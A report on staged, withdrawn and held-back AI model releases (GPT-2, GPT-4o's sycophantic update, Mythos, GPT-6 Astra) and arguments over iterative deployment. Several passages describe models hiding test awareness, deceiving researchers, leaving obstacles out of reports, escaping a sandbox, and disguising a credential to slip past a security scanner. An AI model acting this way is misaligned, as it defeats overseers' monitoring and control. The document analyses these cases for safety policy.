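Developers also correct released models in this way. Mythos 5 gave worse replies than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt of its chat service, and left correcting the model itself to later training. Filters and other protections have also improved between generations. The UK government reported that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one generation's safety rules and several hours for the next.

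### Measuring models that reveal less

Comparisons between versions assume that a measurement means the same thing each time, and this assumption is becoming less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only these mentions would wrongly suggest that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

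The same doubt applies to GPT-5.4. Statements that it was being tested appeared in its reasoning about a fifth as often as in GPT-5.2's. It may have suspected tests less often, or only written down its suspicions less.

Both problems grew with GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI news site Transformer, the model mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested, even though it puts less of its reasoning into words, so its true awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that its results were therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. OpenAI confirmed in its safety report that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The company now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which moves part of the measurement from before release to after it.

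Measuring misbehaviour in real use avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, but it can still miss misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning. OpenAI's graders count a reply as a fabricated fact only if the model's written reasoning shows that it knew the statement was untrue. A later model that fabricated facts just as often but wrote down less of its reasoning would get a lower rate.

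## Case reports of releases that were staged, withdrawn or held back

The misbehaviour rates for the GPT-5 series come from four ordinary releases. Developers have also staged, withdrawn or held back models because they feared a danger or had found one. The same four questions apply to each case: how the model differed from the previous version, what its limited or public release revealed, whether the developer could undo the release, and what the developer changed.

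### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

In 2019, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Size refers to the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger models can generally write more convincing text. Solaiman recorded that OpenAI did research between releases, some of it with outside partners.

Anyone could use the small versions of GPT-2 as soon as they came out, so the stages limited what the public could do with the model rather than how many people had it. Releasing smaller versions first gives a useful warning only if the danger grows gradually with size. If only the largest version could write convincing fake news, months of experience with the smaller ones would reveal little about that danger. OpenAI could withhold the next size, but it couldn't recall one that people had already downloaded.

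GPT-2's release was staged but not iterative, because its four sizes were not corrected versions of one another. Solaiman compared models released between 2018 and 2022 and found that developers limited or closed access to their language models more often after GPT-2. That might mean they had become more careful, or that more large companies could afford to build such models and preferred to keep them private.

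In 2022, Stability AI tried another kind of staged release with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It first ran the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, so the company could no longer monitor how people used the model or cut off anyone who misused it. Solaiman thought substantial research needs several weeks, so Stability AI could not have learned much before the leak.

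The company couldn't undo the leak. Solaiman concluded that developers need to build in safety measures and guard against leaks while a staged release is under way. This is hard if the stage involves giving people the weights, because researchers pass copies to colleagues and a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share their passwords or files.

If a more dangerous model leaked, the result would be much worse than a trial ending early, because the leak would turn a limited release into a single large one without most of the safeguards. Whether a staged release can be reversed therefore depends partly on the security of the weights.

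### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to help GPT-4o make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

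One change added a reward in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, in the laboratory experiments, models trained on simulated users' approval learned to please them. The case is also a real example of a rugged landscape, in which the effect of one change depends on the others. OpenAI had tested its changes one by one, which couldn't show their combined effect.

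#### Why the tests favoured the worse version

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test that followed, people who got the new version seemed to like it.

The warning came from the staff who try out each model by hand, some of whom thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

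A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured the same preferences more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Calculations of how many users a trial needs assume that the developer will recognise harm when it occurs. In this case the sign of harm was that users were pleased, and OpenAI was counting that as success.

#### Four days in public

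OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

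OpenAI could undo the release, and it made a quick partial repair before the slower complete one. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days amounted to a very large trial. The rollback couldn't reverse anything people had already done with the model's encouragement, such as stopping a treatment or sending an angry letter.

OpenAI then changed its release process more than its model. It decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so a rule like LinkedIn's, which allows minor changes, might not have stopped it.

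Public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, so people could cite this case in favour of iterative deployment. But OpenAI didn't need the public to find the fault. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had not yet made this work part of its launch tests. A private test for sycophancy might well have stopped the update.

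OpenAI also learned from public use that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it called one of its biggest lessons. It could have measured the model's flattery in-house, but only real use could show how much that flattery mattered.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A year later, OpenAI discovered a serious fault in a model while only its own staff had access to it. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model differed from earlier ones mainly in its persistence, which also led to the fault, because a model that works for days has more chances to do something unwanted.

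During limited, monitored use by staff, the model acted outside its permitted limits. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior because they suited models that work on shorter tasks. OpenAI paused access, which was easy because no customer depended on the model.

The company then turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so it trained this one to remember them for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole session. Earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

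To check the repairs, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This result is encouraging but limited, because the safeguards were likely to do well on the kind of incident that had inspired them, and the reruns didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

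In the several weeks after OpenAI restored limited access, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It did not publish the number of sessions in that period, so readers cannot judge how strong this evidence is. Even 3,000 sessions, for example, would probably not include a fault that occurs once in 100,000. OpenAI also made the first version of the safeguards deliberately strict, then adjusted them to interrupt users less. Each adjustment was another small configuration change that needed monitoring.

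This case is the best example here of staging and iteration working together, but all of it happened inside the company. A developer planning a single large release could do the same beforehand, so the case supports careful internal deployment but provides little evidence on releasing a series of versions to the public.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had taken this approach with a new model before.

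Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and formed a new tier above Claude Opus. *AI #162*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought that Anthropic had probably scaled up the first phase of training and kept the later phases much the same. The newsletter also gives another possible reason for the restriction: the model was expensive to run, which may have prevented a general release. Danger and cost could both have been reasons, but if cost played a large part, the restriction is weaker evidence of how Anthropic handles danger.

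In the limited stage, Anthropic wanted the chosen organisations to use Mythos to find and repair faults in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This was unusual, because early users in most staged releases help the developer find faults in the model. Repairing this software first can make the later release safer even if the model doesn't change, because attackers who later get a similar model will find fewer weaknesses to exploit.

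Outsiders found it hard to judge how dangerous Mythos was. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but couldn't tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz called Fable 5 an extremely strong model with strong safeguards and mentioned a controversy over them.

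Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the company's record by saying it had held Mythos back for four months. Only two months passed between the preview's announcement and Fable 5's release, so Amodei was presumably counting from before the announcement.

Anthropic released this class of model to the public once it had added enough safeguards. It kept capability at a similar level and changed two other parts of the configuration, the filters and the list of people who could use the model without them. This is a much smaller change than giving everyone the unfiltered model. It is also easier to reverse, since Anthropic can tighten a filter or remove a customer without withdrawing the model from everyone else.

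Ordinary users bore part of the burden of this caution. If the looser filters of Fable 5.2 are as robust as Anthropic believes, the older ones had been blocking many harmless requests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. It had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as a precaution, the company monitored all use of Astra with tools from 7 August, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work. The paper also reports that many research projects had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

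OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days", though only a small group of trusted testers would have its strongest cyber abilities. A few days is long enough to notice a common fault and stop the release, but far too short to study how a model affects the security of other people's systems. The lasting restriction on cyber abilities therefore probably protected the public more than the brief first stage did.

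#### A model that stayed inside

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

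Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the main points and described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). These faults led to the cancellation, and they matter more in a model that works alone for longer, which was the planned improvement.

OpenAI gave up the launch of the new model because it was too unsafe, although it was numbered as a small update and planned for release only about a month after its predecessor. Developers therefore can't infer from a similar name or a short gap between releases that a new version is almost as safe as the last one.

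OpenAI stopped before the release, so it had nothing to undo, and the only burden on the public from this part of the search was the wait for a better model. Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and that someone independent should be able to see how the company reached them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI prevented a disaster or only minor problems.

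Barez also warned that developers can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without fixing its cause, so they need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

#### What came out seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews the report's main findings. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and was better in some tests at hiding its intentions from the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

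The 6.2 models also lost some of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI had described Astra as significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's engineers noticed the loss and partly fixed it by adjusting which dangerous requests the 6.2 models refuse.

These findings compare GPT-6.2 with the last released model, GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1, which it shelved. OpenAI seems to have avoided releasing a much less safe model, but that doesn't mean it found a safer one. The tendency to leave out obstacles is particularly concerning because dishonest reporting was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1.

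Mowshowitz was more pessimistic. He already considered GPT-6 Astra quite misaligned, and he expects tests to become more misleading as models recognise them more often. If they do, a model that gets the same scores as its predecessor is probably less safe. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much evaluation awareness affects these two models' scores. OpenAI strengthened the rest of the configuration with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet, so the released service could be safer even if the model isn't.

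#### A fault that outside testers found

One fault in GPT-6.2 Astra was found before the model's public release. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, got access on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the service, which used the same model with different safeguards.

In one early version, OpenAI switched off the separate filters for biological requests so that the testers could see what the model would refuse by itself. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Earlier models tested the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused them more often. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. A corrected version refused every request in that test.

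The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so customers would probably have been safe from this fault as long as the filters worked. But OpenAI would have released a model with one layer of protection nearly missing. It learned of the fault from a few expert users in four days. An A/B test on ordinary customers would probably never have revealed it, because almost none of them make such requests and the filters would have blocked the few they made.

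Barez's warning applies here too. The corrected version passed the test that had exposed the fault, which is weaker evidence than passing a new test on similar requests. But the episode shows that, with the right testers, developers can learn before release some of what they hope to learn from it.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay about slowing down. It described three separate delays, which news reports sometimes treated as one.

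Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It had also paused the general release of finished new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei explained that the company's classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also delayed giving one frontier model to all its staff while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

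Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on the second and third delays but applied the six weeks to the public release. In the quoted passage, Amodei tied the pause in releases to better classifiers, not to a date. Unlike a pause of fixed length, which can end with the problem unsolved, a pause tied to a safeguard depends on evidence that the safeguard has improved. The delay in training combines the two approaches, since Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

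The delays were also based on different kinds of information. Anthropic held back releases because it had measured its classifiers and found them inadequate. Amodei said the delay in training was not a response to any incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken.

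A delay before training is the easiest kind to undo, because the developer can resume at any time and nobody outside has used the model. The developer also learns the least about the model's faults from this kind of delay. Its value depends entirely on how the developer uses the time. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also wanted to make the weights harder to steal, which addresses the weakness that ended Stable Diffusion's staged release.

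Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a shorter wait of 14 days. During such a wait, staff and outside evaluators can look for faults before the model influences its successor. Two weeks would have been long enough for SecureBio's discovery in GPT-6.2, but may be too short to find a fault that appears only after long use.

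Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Before the delay, Anthropic was also improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, largely with the help of AI, according to an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that ABC News reported.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on choices such as whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading gives the company more influence on its competitors but speeds up the whole field. Critics think Anthropic has already sped up the field. Several safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to letting AI systems build their own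 successors.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's trading doesn't prove that caution benefits a company financially, but it is some evidence that a public company can afford to announce a delay.

### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases show that use can reveal faults that a developer's tests missed, and GPT-4o and the long-running model are two clear examples. They also show that a developer can reverse some releases within days if it runs the model on its own servers. Both conclusions are only about what can happen, so it doesn't matter much whether the cases are typical.

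Reports of faults caught during limited releases don't show how often such releases miss serious faults. Suppose internal use reveals serious faults in four versions of a model, and the developer publishes a report on each. If every other version was sound, internal use caught all the faulty versions. If eight others had serious faults that it missed, it caught only a third of them. Readers of the four reports can't tell which is true.

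Companies also decide how much to publish, and when. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update as "relatively thin" and was delighted with the much fuller one that followed, which gave far more detail about the part that user ratings played. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so people might never have connected a less obvious fault with a change of model. Companies also have reasons to publish stories in which they noticed a danger and acted responsibly. Reports from outsiders such as SecureBio help, but they too depend on the company for access.

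No case includes a comparison with another way of releasing the same model. Nobody knows how GPT-6.1 would have behaved in public use, or whether a longer trial of the GPT-4o update with a small group would have exposed its flattery before the full release. The developers' explanations may be correct, but they gave them after they knew the outcome.

A developer could get better evidence from its routine updates. It could randomly assign half of them to two extra weeks of use by a small group before public release, then count the faults that each half caused among the public. After a few dozen updates, it would have a fair estimate of how well the extra stage prevented common and moderate faults. It couldn't do this for models like Mythos, because it releases too few of them and a single bad result could do too much harm.

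## Arguments over whether lessons from one model carry over to the next

Developers can't run controlled trials on how to release their most powerful models, so they have to reason from earlier models to later ones. OpenAI defends this approach most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do all the mental work people can), to arrive in one leap. If so, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety and also gives society time to adapt.

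This argument has five premises, some of which OpenAI left unstated:

- Progress is continuous, so no release is a leap.
- A model's failures show when people use it.
- Early failures do little enough harm that everyone can recover.
- The next model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply.
- The developer acts on what it learns, even if that means stopping.

### Whether progress is continuous

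OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking because it had at first withheld the model for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. Strictly speaking, the release was staged, not iterative, but Brundage is right that OpenAI watched what happened after each step before taking the next.

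Brundage also objected to where OpenAI seemed to place the burden of proof. A developer that remembers the caution over GPT-2 as an embarrassing overreaction will tend to release models unless somebody can prove an immediate danger. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (Mowshowitz, 2025) likewise pointed out that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears.

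Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions, but rejected the premise that progress is continuous. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 had all seemed to him like plausible jumps. The most important jumps are those where existing safeguards stop working, and the ability that defeats a safeguard may also make its failure more dangerous.

Even steady progress can produce such a jump. In one internal test, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then uploaded its work. OpenAI reported that earlier models had given up. If a hole takes an hour to find, a model that gives up after 50 minutes will look contained, but a 40% increase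 in persistence, to 70 minutes, raises the escape rate from zero to 100%.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that early results with reasoning models in 2023 convinced him that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people within a lifetime. He now expects further jumps at least as large as the earlier ones in the next few years, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. If each new model is a large jump, releasing often doesn't keep the steps between models small.

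### Failures that nobody notices

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth examined the premise that failures become visible in use. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, people will probably be fine. He concluded that catastrophe is most likely where the process fails, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it can fail.

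Two reasons that lessons from one model may not carry over to the next were already well known. Capabilities might rise so suddenly that developers must get the first dangerous system right, or a system might behave well only to deceive the people watching it. But problems can also stay hidden without deception. Training on human ratings rewards answers that look good to the raters, so it can remove the faults they notice while leaving others in place.

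People may also fail to ask the right question. In a 2020 post, Wentworth imagined someone who gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans online. The person never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb.

Suppose Heron 1 has 80 faults that users can notice and 20 that they can't. Each new version appears to fix half of the noticeable faults, but a fifth of these repairs only hide the fault.

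| Version | Noticeable faults | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Heron 2 | 40 | 28 |
| Heron 3 | 20 | 32 |
| Heron 4 | 10 | 34 |

The total number of faults falls from 100 to 44, so iteration has helped. But the developer sees the noticeable faults fall by almost 90% and doesn't see the hidden ones rise by 70%. If the hidden faults are the serious ones, Heron 4 could be more dangerous than Heron 1.

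One reply is that developers don't depend on complaints alone. OpenAI's long-running model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a security scanner blocked the attempt because it used a credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only while its program was running, so the scanner didn't detect it. However, the model described this workaround in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, where OpenAI could read it.

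This kind of monitoring may not work for much longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or inventing a cover story for their monitors. The sources are unnamed and Mills gave no rates, so it's hard to tell how common this is. If it is common, wider use will reveal less about each new model than it did about the last.

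### The attempt that must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that success with weaker systems would prove little about aligning more powerful ones, because he expected many of the problems to appear only at dangerous levels of ability. He thought people could probably learn to align a very powerful AI if they had unlimited attempts. But if they failed on the "first critical try", his term for the first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone, they would not get another.

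Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agreed that the critical attempt has to succeed, but disputed that developers can learn little before it. They can build small examples of alignment failures, test methods on them and study how models work internally, much as in any other research. Christiano thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because developers can continue without solving the problem and have no clear way to tell which of their experiments resemble the critical case.

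I find Christiano's distinction persuasive, but it is a better argument for experiments than for public releases, because a developer can do most of this research in a laboratory.

 Christiano's reply therefore supports learning from weaker models without settling whether the public should be using them at the time.

In a 2025 plan, Anthropic proposed making several attempts at alignment before release. If the developer's checks find signs of misalignment, it looks for the rough cause, rewinds the later part of training and tries again until the model appears well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes its plans.

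Repeated attempts will eventually produce a model that passes the safety checks, but only better training or better checks make a passing model more likely to be safe. Suppose one attempt in five produces a dangerous model, and the checks catch 90% of dangerous models and pass all safe ones. The first model to pass then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If four attempts in five produce a dangerous model, the chance is 29%.

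OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it expected to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. In 2025, it added that it might test risky models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release the technologies an AI develops rather than the AI itself.

The July escape into Hugging Face's systems casts doubt on how well the secure settings contain models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved had reduced safeguards and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later called for safety documentation before further frontier training, extending its caution to a stage that the 2025 argument had treated mainly as a place to learn safely.

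### What carries over to a new model

In 2025, OpenAI already considered insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026, it acknowledged that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power. This weakens the premise that the next model resembles the last, but OpenAI hasn't abandoned that premise.

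Some lessons last longer than others. If Heron's users get past its filter by misspelling drug names, a list of their misspellings may soon be out of date, but knowing that people misspell blocked words will still be useful for Heron 10. A developer that has practised withdrawing a model will also withdraw the next one faster, even if it fails in an unfamiliar way.

So earlier releases can teach a developer how to look for faults and respond to them, without showing that the next model is safe.

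### Incentives to keep releasing

The remaining premise is that the developer acts on what it learns. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's pauses and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra show that it sometimes acts on what it learns. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment could be great, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

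Stopping would cost companies the revenue that releases bring in. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) blamed the companies' decision to keep building on commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

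A refusal may also achieve little if a competitor agrees instead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

Competition can also leave a developer too little time to learn from one version before releasing the next. Suppose reports of a certain harm take eight weeks to reach Heron's developer. If it releases a version every twelve weeks, it can use the reports on each version to correct the next. If a rival's launch makes it release every six weeks instead, each new version comes out before the reports on the previous one arrive.

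Releases also give competitors information. Mowshowitz argued that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest and investment in AI, and that rivals can learn from a public model by training on its answers or working out how it was built. Even a brief disclosure can spread a method. When OpenAI's long-running model uploaded its results to GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one produced by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Faster competition gives every developer less time to find faults, a harm that counts of rule-breaking replies don't measure.

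Amodei replies that competition can also reward caution. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could well spread cheap precautions, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of revenue. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is very real.

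According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become widespread until the industry has common safety standards. This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when OpenAI presented steady releases as an advantage for safety.

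### The risk of keeping models inside

A model can still be dangerous when its developer restricts it to its own staff. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could misuse a model, thieves could steal its weights, and the model could act against its developer's wishes. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

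Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but that staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. A fault in such a model could affect its successor's code or training data before anyone outside the company could notice it.

Keeping models internal also leaves society less prepared. If a company uses five generations privately and releases only the sixth, it adjusts to each generation in turn, while the public has to adjust to all six at once. Defenders also get less time to use the new abilities. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki considered the need for defensive AI the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

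Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters, prepare its cloud services, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks such as making presentations. None of this work helps it build a more capable successor. If companies expect to make much more money from being first to superintelligence than from selling today's models, they could come to have an incentive to keep their best models private instead of releasing them.

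Patel also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to help build its successor. This is convincing for a model that deceives its users or escapes its sandbox, but less so for a well-behaved model whose filters can't stop determined criminals, because a company can choose and supervise the staff who use it. Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon can't be trusted to catch sabotage in a data centre. The two tasks overlap, but a company could be much better at one than the other.

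### Proposals to slow or space out the steps

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Wang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period before staff can use a new model. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For the next 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, the developer could use that version only for safety tests. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

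The developer would learn whatever its testers could find in those ten days, before using the model in its ordinary work. But ten days is short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Wang suggests lengthening the wait as models develop faults that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents.

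The main drawback would be slower research, since staff would have to use an older model in the meantime. Training could continue; Wang decided against blocking it because developers might submit fewer versions for testing and improved methods would accumulate during the delay. The next model could then be a larger step, which would defeat part of the purpose.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is narrower, applying only to the use of a new model for AI research. It is part of a plan for legislation that also covers risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and the overall pace of development. The wait would give evaluators more time than Wang's initial 10 days, and the company could still learn from using the model for other work.

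A waiting period might not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37. Researchers lose little because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

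Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligent system, and no record of past releases can settle that question.

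A limit on the computing power that companies use for research would work sooner than a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer such a cap but would ideally combine the two, because a waiting period has more lasting benefits. A cap spaces out new models but doesn't require the developer to learn anything in particular about each one.

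Patel would require public use during Amodei's waiting period, so no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), similarly wants companies to use only publicly released models for internal research.

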